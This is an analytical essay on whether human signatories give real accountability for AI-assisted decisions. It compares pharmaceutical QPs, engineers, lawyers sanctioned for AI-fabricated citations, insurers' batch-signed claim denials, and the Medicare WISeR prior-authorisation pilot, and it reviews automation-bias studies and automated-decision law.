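
1. An expert in the manufacturing process describes exactly what the model is for, including rare inputs.
2. The expert sets the pass marks before testing begins, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces.
3. The company tests it on data that played no part in its training.
4. The company records which features of the data led to each result, and someone reviews whether they were sensible ones.
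5. After any change to the model or the process around it, the company decides whether to retest, and must justify a decision not to.

The draft does not mention the Qualified Person (QP). A tested model would presumably become part of the quality system that QPs already rely on, so a QP might be responsible for tablets that only a model had inspected.

Requiring identical outputs helps with answerability because an investigator can rerun the model and see what happened, but it does not make the outputs correct. Robodebt's software, for example, gave the same wrong answer every time.

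The ban on language models may not survive. The consultation closed in October 2025, and according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026), the responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EU inspectors' group, says in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters must decide whether to base the rule on the AI's possible effects on products and patients instead of on the type of model. EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026, and its topics included human oversight and accountability. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, found no final text by 11 August. The inspectors' group aims to deliver one in the last quarter of the year.

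Drapeau, who has worked in pharmaceutical manufacturing, points to a passage in the draft about humans who make decisions with a model's help. Under the draft, a company that tests the model less because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's performance as it would any manual process, and perhaps have someone review every output.

Drapeau would approve reviewers only for one version of one system and one task, after testing them on errors that examiners already know about. The test would check whether a reviewer can spot an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. A government could test its own signatories this way, and it would learn more from the results than from their job titles. Drapeau concedes that automation bias makes the reviewer's task harder, and he offers no evidence that reviewers who pass such a test stay alert afterwards.

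He also argues that a person and a model can share work but not a signature. He is right about software, but QPs do divide responsibility among themselves in writing.

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US medicines regulator to a small manufacturer in Michigan, shows what can go wrong when nobody reviews an AI's work. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors found that it had not validated its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process works reliably. The company replied that the AI agent's output had never mentioned this legal requirement. The regulator answered that an authorised person in the company's quality unit must review and clear anything AI produces for such purposes.

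The company had worse problems than its use of AI. Inspectors also found insects and filth, and it had released products without testing them for microbes. But it had used AI to write its specifications. If an AI leaves an impurity out of a specification, as valsartan's specification did, contaminated batches can pass and their certificates can still be accurate.

### Sealing a design that AI produced

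Engineering regulators have mostly restated the existing rule. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, reports a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses. It passes on to Idaho's engineers a 2025 statement by NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, under which engineers keep ultimate responsibility, check AI results independently, and do not use AI to work outside their competence. Idaho has not made the statement law.

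PEGNL, the regulator in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, welcomes suitable AI tools in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI* (2026), but says that using one "does not transfer or reduce professional accountability". FBPE similarly allows AI to assist an engineer's judgement but not to replace it.

Under the North Carolina engineering board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), an engineer who uses AI must verify the input data, keep records of inputs and outputs, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

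Read literally, that rule would exclude some good designs. Suppose a program searches 50,000 arrangements of steel beams and proposes the lightest that is strong enough. No engineer could repeat the search by hand, but an engineer can calculate whether the proposed frame will carry its load. A more sensible rule would require the engineer to reproduce the calculation that shows the building is safe, which would also have exposed the flaw in the Hyatt connection.

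The rule against using AI outside one's competence may matter more in practice, because engineers have the most to gain from AI in work they could not do themselves, which is also the work they are least able to check. It is unclear whether any board has yet disciplined an engineer for sealing a design produced by AI.

### Four conditions for a meaningful certificate

The two professions suggest what a signature needs if it is to be more than a formality.

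1. A specification to test against. Somebody must set the standard in advance, and the test must be one that the product can fail.
2. Independence from production. The signatory should not gain by approving. Neither profession fully achieves this, since manufacturers employ QPs and clients pay engineers, so both depend on an outside regulator.
3. A licence to lose. Most sanctions for Robodebt's officials lapsed when they left the public service, whereas a licensing board can act against engineers wherever they now work. It also does not have to prove a crime.
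4. An affordable refusal. Withholding the signature should be enough to stop the product, and should not cost the signatory a job.

Parts of a benefits decision meet the first condition. The law sets the rates and the income rules, so a tester can work out the right payments for sample cases and compare them with the computer's. The tester has to work from the statute because an agency's own rules may conflict with it, as they did in Robodebt.

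A visa decision often fails the same condition. An official may have to judge whether a visitor will leave at the end of the trip, and no test at the time can settle that. Later evidence is also one-sided, because the government can count the people it admitted who overstayed but can't find out whether those it refused would have left. It can at least check whether similar applicants receive similar answers. But a few tablets can represent a whole batch because they all come from the same mix, and applicants are not uniform in that way.

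Neither kind of decision is made with much independence. The official who approves a system usually works for the agency that wants the savings, just as a Qualified Person (QP) works for the company that wants to sell the medicine. But an inspector can visit and read the QP's register. For benefits decisions, the closest equivalent is an ombudsman, and Australian officials misled theirs.

Benefits and visa officials generally need no professional licence. In Australia, most people who charge for immigration advice must be lawyers or register with a body that can strike them off, but the officials who decide applications need not do either. A government could license the people who certify its AI systems, but it would take years to establish a profession with agreed standards and a board willing to enforce them.

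Whether an official can safely refuse to sign depends on what happens to the citizen in the meantime. Keeping a batch of medicine in quarantine usually harms nobody, because other batches are available. A debt notice can also wait, since the person keeps the money until somebody certifies the debt. A new benefit claim cannot wait, because the claimant may have nothing to live on, so an official who refuses to sign would need the power to order interim payments. A visa applicant hoping to attend a funeral would need a decision from a human official within days.

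The professional model therefore suits the automated calculation of debts and payments best. A licensed certifier could test a particular version against the statute, using cases written by an outside body, and the system would stay off until the certifier signed. A licence would not give a visa officer a specification to check decisions against, so the officer's signature on a refusal could give the applicant little more than someone to question.

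## Lawyers who sign court papers written by AI

Lawyers who use AI to write court papers offer a natural test of the proposal for named signatories. If personal liability makes signatories check a machine's work anywhere, it should do so here, because the signatory is a licensed professional whom courts can punish personally and the most notorious kind of error is easy to catch. AI language models sometimes invent court cases, complete with judges and quotations, which lawyers call hallucinations. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, usually within minutes, whereas a visa officer has no way to look up whether a visitor will go home.

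### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules defines what a lawyer's signature means in American federal courts, and Judge Castel explained how it applies to AI in *Mata v. Avianca*, a June 2023 ruling. By signing or filing a paper, a lawyer certifies that, as far as he or she knows after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A lawyer who made a reasonable inquiry can therefore be wrong without breaking the rule. An American certifying officer, by contrast, owes the government for an illegal payment however carefully he or she checked it. The lawyer's duty continues after signing, and a lawyer who keeps relying on a paper after learning that it is wrong also breaks the rule.

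A court can fine a lawyer who breaks Rule 11, and must normally hold the law firm jointly responsible. The penalty may not exceed what is needed to deter repetition. If the other side asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the paper. Under the precedents that Castel applied, a judge can impose sanctions without such a request only if the lawyer acted in bad faith, not merely carelessly.

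English lawyers' duties come mainly from their professional codes. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court, and solicitors remain accountable for work others do on their behalf. Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, held that lawyers who use AI for legal research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments. Courts can respond to a breach with public criticism, costs orders, referral to a regulator or proceedings for contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. A lawyer is in contempt only if they knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true.

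### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the treaty that governs airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had no right to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers while Schwartz continued to do the work.

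The firm's research service gave only limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and then asked for supporting cases. At least six of the cases it produced did not exist. LoDuca read Schwartz's draft for "flow" and grammar, did not look up any of the cases, and signed under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

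Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, lying that he was on vacation when Schwartz was the one away. Schwartz then drafted an affidavit, a sworn statement, and LoDuca signed it without asking any questions. ChatGPT had generated the texts attached to the affidavit. One of them, *Varghese*, begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a different person's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for the full decision without finding it, but did not mention this.

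On 25 May, Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT. He testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He found that LoDuca had made no inquiry and that Schwartz had avoided confirming what he had strong reason to suspect. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to send his ruling to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth when Avianca first raised the problem.

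LoDuca's position was much like that of a government signatory. He signed work that a colleague had done with AI, and he trusted it because he trusted the colleague, as Robodebt's ministers and secretaries had trusted their colleagues.

### Ayinde v Haringey

The *Mata* case became famous, and Willison (2025) recalls in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he assumed it would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake. He now calls that assumption naive. The leading English case came two years after *Mata*.

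Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey, a London borough, to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. Haringey Law Centre instructed a barrister for him, Sarah Forey, who signed the grounds of claim. She cited five cases that did not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law required councils to house people during a review, although the relevant section says only that they "may".

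When the council's lawyers challenged the cases, a letter from Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the law centre, called them "cosmetic errors" that could easily be explained, according to the Law Gazette. Forey said she had photocopied and tabulated the cases. Mr Justice Ritchie replied that nobody could photocopy a case that did not exist, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Judge blasts claimant lawyers for “appalling professional behaviour” in JR proceedings*. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court* adds that he cut her fee by a further £2,000, disallowed £5,000 of the law centre's fees, and had his judgment sent to the regulator.

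In June 2025 two senior judges considered whether to start contempt proceedings against Forey, who had denied in a signed witness statement that she had used AI. In a passage quoted by Mountford Chambers, the judges said that either she had deliberately included fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Both would be contempt. They decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator instead. They warned other lawyers not to treat this decision as a precedent.

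The judges also cleared Hussain, whom Ritchie had criticised. Ayinde had by then agreed to let the court see his lawyers' confidential correspondence. According to 11KBW (2025), whose barrister represented Hussain, it showed that she had "acted appropriately throughout". The judges also saw no question of contempt by her supervisor, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe.

Because Forey had signed the document, it was immediately clear whom to question. But the first judge wrongly blamed a paralegal, and the second hearing did not establish how the false cases had got into the document. Courts can punish a signatory without finding out what went wrong, but people cannot correct a fault in the process until someone has explained how it happened.

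Sharp also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers check, and warned that courts would ask whether they had done so. Lawyers have continued to make the mistake. Dino (2026) reports in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* that Abishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer, cited AI-invented cases in his reply to disciplinary charges that followed a criminal conviction. He almost certainly knew that his licence was at stake. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) struck him off in its first case about a lawyer's use of AI, although nobody had alleged dishonesty.

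### The count so far

The best record of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept since 2025. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334 decisions worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

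The quarterly figures have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this fall may be because decisions reach the database late. It grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, more than it lists for the fourth quarter so far.

Most of the American filers are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October and found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

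The largest sum in those lawyers' cases was $110,204, which a federal court in Oregon imposed in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* through orders in December 2025 and March 2026. After the fake cases came to light, the filers deleted them but kept the legal claims the cases were supposed to support, which the court called a cover-up. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, which may well have cost them more than the fine. The median is $3,000 among lawyers' cases for which the database records a sum.

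Many cases end without a financial penalty. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association in July, counted 97 monetary sanctions among 524 American cases from 2025 (19 per cent) and 58 among 668 from 2026 (9 per cent). Courts had less time to deal with the later cases, so the drop may not last. Judges disagree about how severe to be. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

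### Counts and rates

These figures do not show that lawyers have become more careless, because lawyers have also used AI more. Suppose that in one year AI helps to write 10,000 court papers and 2 per cent of them, or 200, contain an invented case. If a few years later it helps to write 200,000 and only 0.5 per cent contain one, there are 1,000 bad papers. That is five times as many, although each paper is a quarter as likely to be bad.

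The database does not record lawyers who check their citations, so liability may be preventing thousands of errors that nobody can count. Judges and opponents have probably also become quicker to look for fake citations. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Clio sells software to law firms, and this is the wrong comparison anyway, because most of those court cases may have involved no AI.

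The recent fall is equally hard to interpret. Robert reports that Charlotin largely attributes it to better AI tools, which would mean that lawyers are no more careful than before. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites evidence that invented citations did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models, although the newest model it mentions, GPT-5.1, is no longer current. Errors may also have become harder to spot. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) reports that an American appeals court observed in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. To find these errors, someone has to read the case, not just search for its name.

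No study seems to have measured how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, or whether sanctions change lawyers' behaviour. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that courts have imposed heavier sanctions after finding that lighter ones did not deter lawyers, but that finding is the judges' impression rather than a measurement. Researchers could get closer to an answer by checking every citation in a random sample of court papers from before and after a court tightened its rules.

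People who represent themselves account for more of the recorded American cases than lawyers do. Rule 11 covers both groups, and only lawyers have a licence to lose, but the difference in cases does not show that a licence makes people careful. People who represent themselves also have less access to legal databases, and nobody knows how many of them use AI.

Sanctions have failed in some cases. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer cited six fake cases, added more when the other side objected, and added more again in a reply that admitted "a serious error", for a total of 23. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a lawyer who let other people use his court login to file papers that he had neither written nor read. In 2025 the court imposed a financial penalty and restricted further motions. More motions followed, nearly all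 with signs of AI fabrication, and in June 2026 the judge granted sanctions again. These cases are extreme, and most lawyers caught once may well check everything afterwards.

### What follows for government signatories

Courts can always identify the lawyer who signed a paper, but some lawyers still do not take the few minutes needed to check what they sign. One reason is that a penalty deters only people who see the risk. Schwartz believed that ChatGPT could not invent a case, and LoDuca believed that Schwartz had done the research. Automation bias may also make a wary signatory less alert.

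The penalties may also be too small. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours, worth $600, to look up and read the cases in a brief. If one unchecked brief in 50 leads to a $3,000 fine, skipping the check costs an average of $60 in fines. It also risks public embarrassment and suspension, but a busy lawyer may not think about those risks until it is too late.

Government signatories would probably check less reliably than lawyers. In both *Mata* and *Ayinde*, the opposing lawyers found the fake citations because they had the training and a strong motive to look. Someone who receives a wrong benefits decision often has no lawyer, so the official who signed it is less likely to be caught. Checking would also take longer, because an official who doubts an AI's summary of a medical file has to read the file.

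Asking for a more explicit promise is unlikely to help much, since LoDuca had already signed under penalty of perjury. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, California's state bar has proposed a rule that lawyers must verify their citations, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a court paper must vouch that its citations are not fabricated. It would be better for the court's filing system to search for every cited case and reject any paper that cites one it cannot find. A benefits agency could likewise have ordinary software compare each figure in an AI-drafted decision with the claimant's records, so that the official can spend their time on questions that need judgement.

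Citation-checking software cannot show that the signatory has thought about the case. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes documents that a licensed lawyer signed but that reflected no lawyer's analysis, and points out that missing analysis is much harder to prove than an invented case. An official who approves a well-written refusal without thinking would be just as hard to catch.

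Courts reward honesty, which partly answers the Finnish worry that liability makes people hide mistakes. The judges in *Lnu* wrote that they might have imposed lighter sanctions if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their filing. A government could likewise offer lighter sanctions to signatories who promptly report their own errors.

Rule 11 also gives employers a reason to help the lawyers who sign. Facing joint responsibility in *Mata*, the firm paid for a larger research subscription and arranged training on AI. Schwartz had turned to ChatGPT because the old subscription covered federal cases poorly. An agency that shared the penalty with its signatory would have a similar reason to pay for the time and records that checking requires.

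## Doctors who sign refusals prepared by a computer

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the law there already requires the sign-off on each decision that some people want for government AI. But some doctors who sign these refusals have had almost no time to check anything, whereas the lawyers who filed invented cases could have looked them up in minutes.

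### How Cigna's doctors signed

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". Cheryl Dopke, one of Cigna's medical directors, signed the refusal letter. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, she refused about 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

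Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to check some claims against a list the company had drawn up of tests and the illnesses for which it would pay for each one. The software sent mismatches to a medical director, who signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took ten seconds. Internal records showed that the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

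Before PxDx, a nurse and then a medical director normally reviewed a claim before Cigna refused it. The review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. Review by a doctor protected patients partly by making small refusals too expensive, and PxDx removed that protection by making the doctor's signature almost free. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test.

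Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent to do so. On that estimate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have stood without anyone reading the file. When Van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx sped up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody lost care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the figures were for refusals. Cigna is right that PxDx did not stop anyone having the test, though patients who receive an unexpected bill may hesitate to have another.

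Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A news report republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, describes a Cigna medical director named Day, who reviewed more serious cases that nurses had flagged. She thought the nurses' files contained errors that could lead to wrongful refusals, and took time to correct them. She was under pressure to work faster or risk dismissal.

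### Whether pushing a button counts

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, saying their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because it was doctors who used PxDx. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed, holding that such a plan does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

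He took the same view of a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that the doctors, at 1.2 seconds a case, allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

This early ruling assumed the patients' allegations were true, but Cigna's evidence persuaded the judge that three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. He dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition went forward. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" and denied breaking federal benefits law in the plaintiffs' cases.

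By August 2026 only two plaintiffs remained. *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026), written for both sides, records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and that the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. The patients sued the company, not the doctors who signed the letters, so those doctors have faced no penalty in this case for signing them.

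Legislators have tried to ensure that a clinician actually makes the decision. In 2024 California passed SB 1120, which lets insurers use AI in these reviews but bars the software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must decide and consider the individual patient's circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each such refusal and exercise independent judgement. Knight dates the Arizona law to July 2026 in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, written for the health-technology company CureIS Healthcare. Neither law sets a minimum time for each case.

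Knight also argues that when someone challenges an old refusal, most health plans can show that a person looked at it, but far fewer can show the data and rules that person saw. She is promoting a company in this business, but the point is sound, because a doctor could hardly defend an old decision if nobody could reconstruct the information it was based on.

### The Medicare pilot

The federal government now requires human review of refusals in one of its own programmes. Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65, has traditionally paid for most treatment without advance approval. Since 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has been testing advance approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test will last six years, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model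 Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025).

The test covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee operations, and excludes emergencies. A doctor either asks a technology company for approval before treatment or treats the patient and lets the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company's software compares the paperwork with Medicare's existing rules. CMS requires a licensed clinician to decide every refusal. The treating doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

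The company earns a share of the money that its refusals save. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, put the maximum share at 20 per cent in March 2026. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, puts it at 25 per cent. As safeguards, CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* allows the company only one payment per patient for each service, cancels that payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds, and reduces the company's earnings if its decisions are late or inaccurate.

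If the service costs $1,000 and the company's share is 20 per cent, the company earns $200 when a refusal stands and nothing when it approves the service, leaving aside a further discount that CMS applies. EFF found in the released records that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, so a careless company would still receive at least $180. According to the newsletter, the same records include a warning from CMS's own actuary of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". Losing the payment after a successful appeal is a stronger deterrent, but it works only if patients and doctors persist.

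The clinician who signs works within this arrangement, much as a Qualified Person works for the company that wants to sell the medicine. WISeR clinicians could lose their professional licences, and CMS says it audits the companies. It is unclear whether any clinician has faced discipline for a WISeR refusal.

### What has happened so far

The most reliable early result is a fall in the volume of services. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the baseline, and the other covered services by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services that did not need approval did not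 change significantly, which suggests that the programme caused the fall. The study can't show whether the patients needed the care they did not receive.

Approval rates are harder to interpret. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine relays figures from a Washington Post analysis that EFF cited in its lawsuit. In Texas, the companies approved 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after human review, compared with 92 per cent in the private plans that many Medicare patients choose. CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a lower rate is not surprising. If the figures are right, human reviewers reversed more than half of the initial non-approvals, so they were not simply confirming the computer's decisions. They may have reversed them because doctors sent better paperwork the second time.

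In Washington, one contractor had approved only 47 per cent of requests by 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. CMS ordered Virtix, which handles requests there, to submit a plan for correcting its missed deadlines. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. Michael Edgerly, a veteran who could not walk because of back pain, waited about three weeks for a refusal and another four for Virtix to approve his injection.

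Congress had no chance to stop the programme before it began. Fu (2026), in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, reports that the Government Accountability Office found in May that CMS should have submitted the programme for review. Senate Democrats later tried to end it but lost on a party-line vote. CMS plans to expand the programme.

Afzal, a commentator interviewed by Medical Device Network, wants the arrangement recommended in this proposal, in which a named reviewer signs every refusal and the reasons are given in plain language. The reasons would probably help patients more than the name. Knowing who had signed his refusal only gave Van Terheyden someone to suspect.

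### How long a signature takes

The number of signatories an agency needs is the number of decisions a day, multiplied by the minutes each one takes, divided by the minutes in a working day. A seven-hour day has 420 minutes, so an official who spends ten minutes on each case can decide 42. For 10,000 decisions a day:

| Time for each decision | Decisions per signatory per day | Signatories needed |
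|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 42 | About 240 |
| 2 minutes | 210 | 48 |
| 30 seconds | 840 | 12 |
| 2.5 seconds | About 10,000 | 1 |

One person signing all 10,000 cases would have about twice as long for each as Cigna's doctors had. If Dopke had spent ten minutes on each of her 121,000 refusals, the work would have taken more than eleven years. Nobody can read a file in two seconds, so heavier penalties on a signatory in that position would probably lead to resignations or a backlog of unsigned cases.

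An agency can reduce signatories' workload by asking them to sign only refusals, as WISeR does. If the software approves 80 per cent of 10,000 cases, the remaining 2,000 need 48 signatories at ten minutes a case. Wrong approvals then go through without human review, which is usually tolerable when the result is a small overpayment but not when the agency is licensing someone to drive a lorry. CMS has also planned to exempt doctors whose requests it approves at least 90 per cent of the time, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. That would leave reviewers more time for other doctors' requests.

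The number of refusals under WISeR looks manageable. EFF found that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, or roughly 320 each working day. About eight full-time clinicians could have spent ten minutes on each refusal. The companies would have needed more people to read the requests they approved, but a company that rushed its reviewers could not blame the volume.

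Spending ten minutes on each of PxDx's 300,000 refusals would have taken about 170 doctors. Alan Muney, who helped to develop the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be inefficient. He may be right, but if reviewing a claim properly costs more than the test, the insurer can pay for the test, as Cigna had done before.

### Does accountability make people check?

Signatories need time to check a refusal, but those who have it may still follow the computer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces this tendency in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They gave students a simulated flight task in which a computer monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but it sometimes missed a problem or recommended something that the instruments contradicted.

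In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students without the computer aid responded correctly to about 97 per cent of the events that the aid missed, while students who had it responded correctly to about 59 per cent. In the 2000 study, some students expected to have to justify their results afterwards, and the researchers varied what they had to justify. Those who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Having to justify other things, such as speed, did not help in the same way.

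Accountability can reduce automation bias, but the effect depends on what people answer for, and Cigna's scorecards measured speed. The students also knew that someone would question them shortly afterwards, whereas an official may sign for years before anyone asks about a case. In an experiment with professional pilots, telling them that they were accountable did not reduce their errors, although pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer mistakes.

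Experiments with current kinds of AI suggest that the problem persists even when people have time and training, and have money at stake. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT available. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. They had more than twelve minutes per case, compared with ten in the calculation above. The trial was small and used invented patients, so it does not show how often doctors in a clinic would make the same mistake.

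Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant that the researchers secretly controlled to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. In another, the researchers paid participants for each correct answer and told them how they had done, which improved their performance, but a wrong assistant still lowered it. These payments were a much smaller incentive than the loss of a career, but they came immediately and on every item, which penalties for officials never do.

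In a 2025 experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked an AI's labels on images, and they accepted more wrong labels when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. A benefits system would create the same temptation to accept errors if an official could approve a refusal with one click but had to justify overriding it in writing. Requiring a short reason for both choices would be fairer.

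In a 2022 review, Ben Green examined whether 41 oversight policies take account of such evidence. Some banned decisions made by software alone, some required officials to keep the power to override it, and others required officials' involvement to be meaningful. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. But students who had to justify their accuracy performed better, so his conclusion may be too strong for a small caseload with close supervision. His conclusion fits Cigna well, because the doctors' signatures let the company say that doctors had decided.

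### When the law counts a decision as human

The EU right that Finland's law had to accommodate covers only purely automated decisions, so European law also had to settle whether a person who relies on a computer's output has made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a person turned down by a lender that had received a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision.

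The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, but the same reasoning could apply to a government department that buys risk scores from a contractor. The contractor's score could then count as the decision even if an official signed the refusal.

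"Draws strongly" is hard to apply to a conscientious official. Someone who reads every file and agrees with an accurate system 98 per cent of the time might look the same in the statistics as someone who reads nothing. Guidance from European data protection authorities instead focuses on whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. An Amsterdam appeal court took a similar approach in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

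Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The act does not specify how long the human must spend or what they must read, but the government can make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

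The act allows most automated decisions if there are safeguards. The organisation must give people information about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. People lose these rights if the decision counts as human. A department therefore gains from saying that its officials decide, as the Department for Work and Pensions already claims. A rubber stamp could leave a claimant worse off than no signature, because the claimant would lose the right to ask for a human when a human had made the decision in name only.

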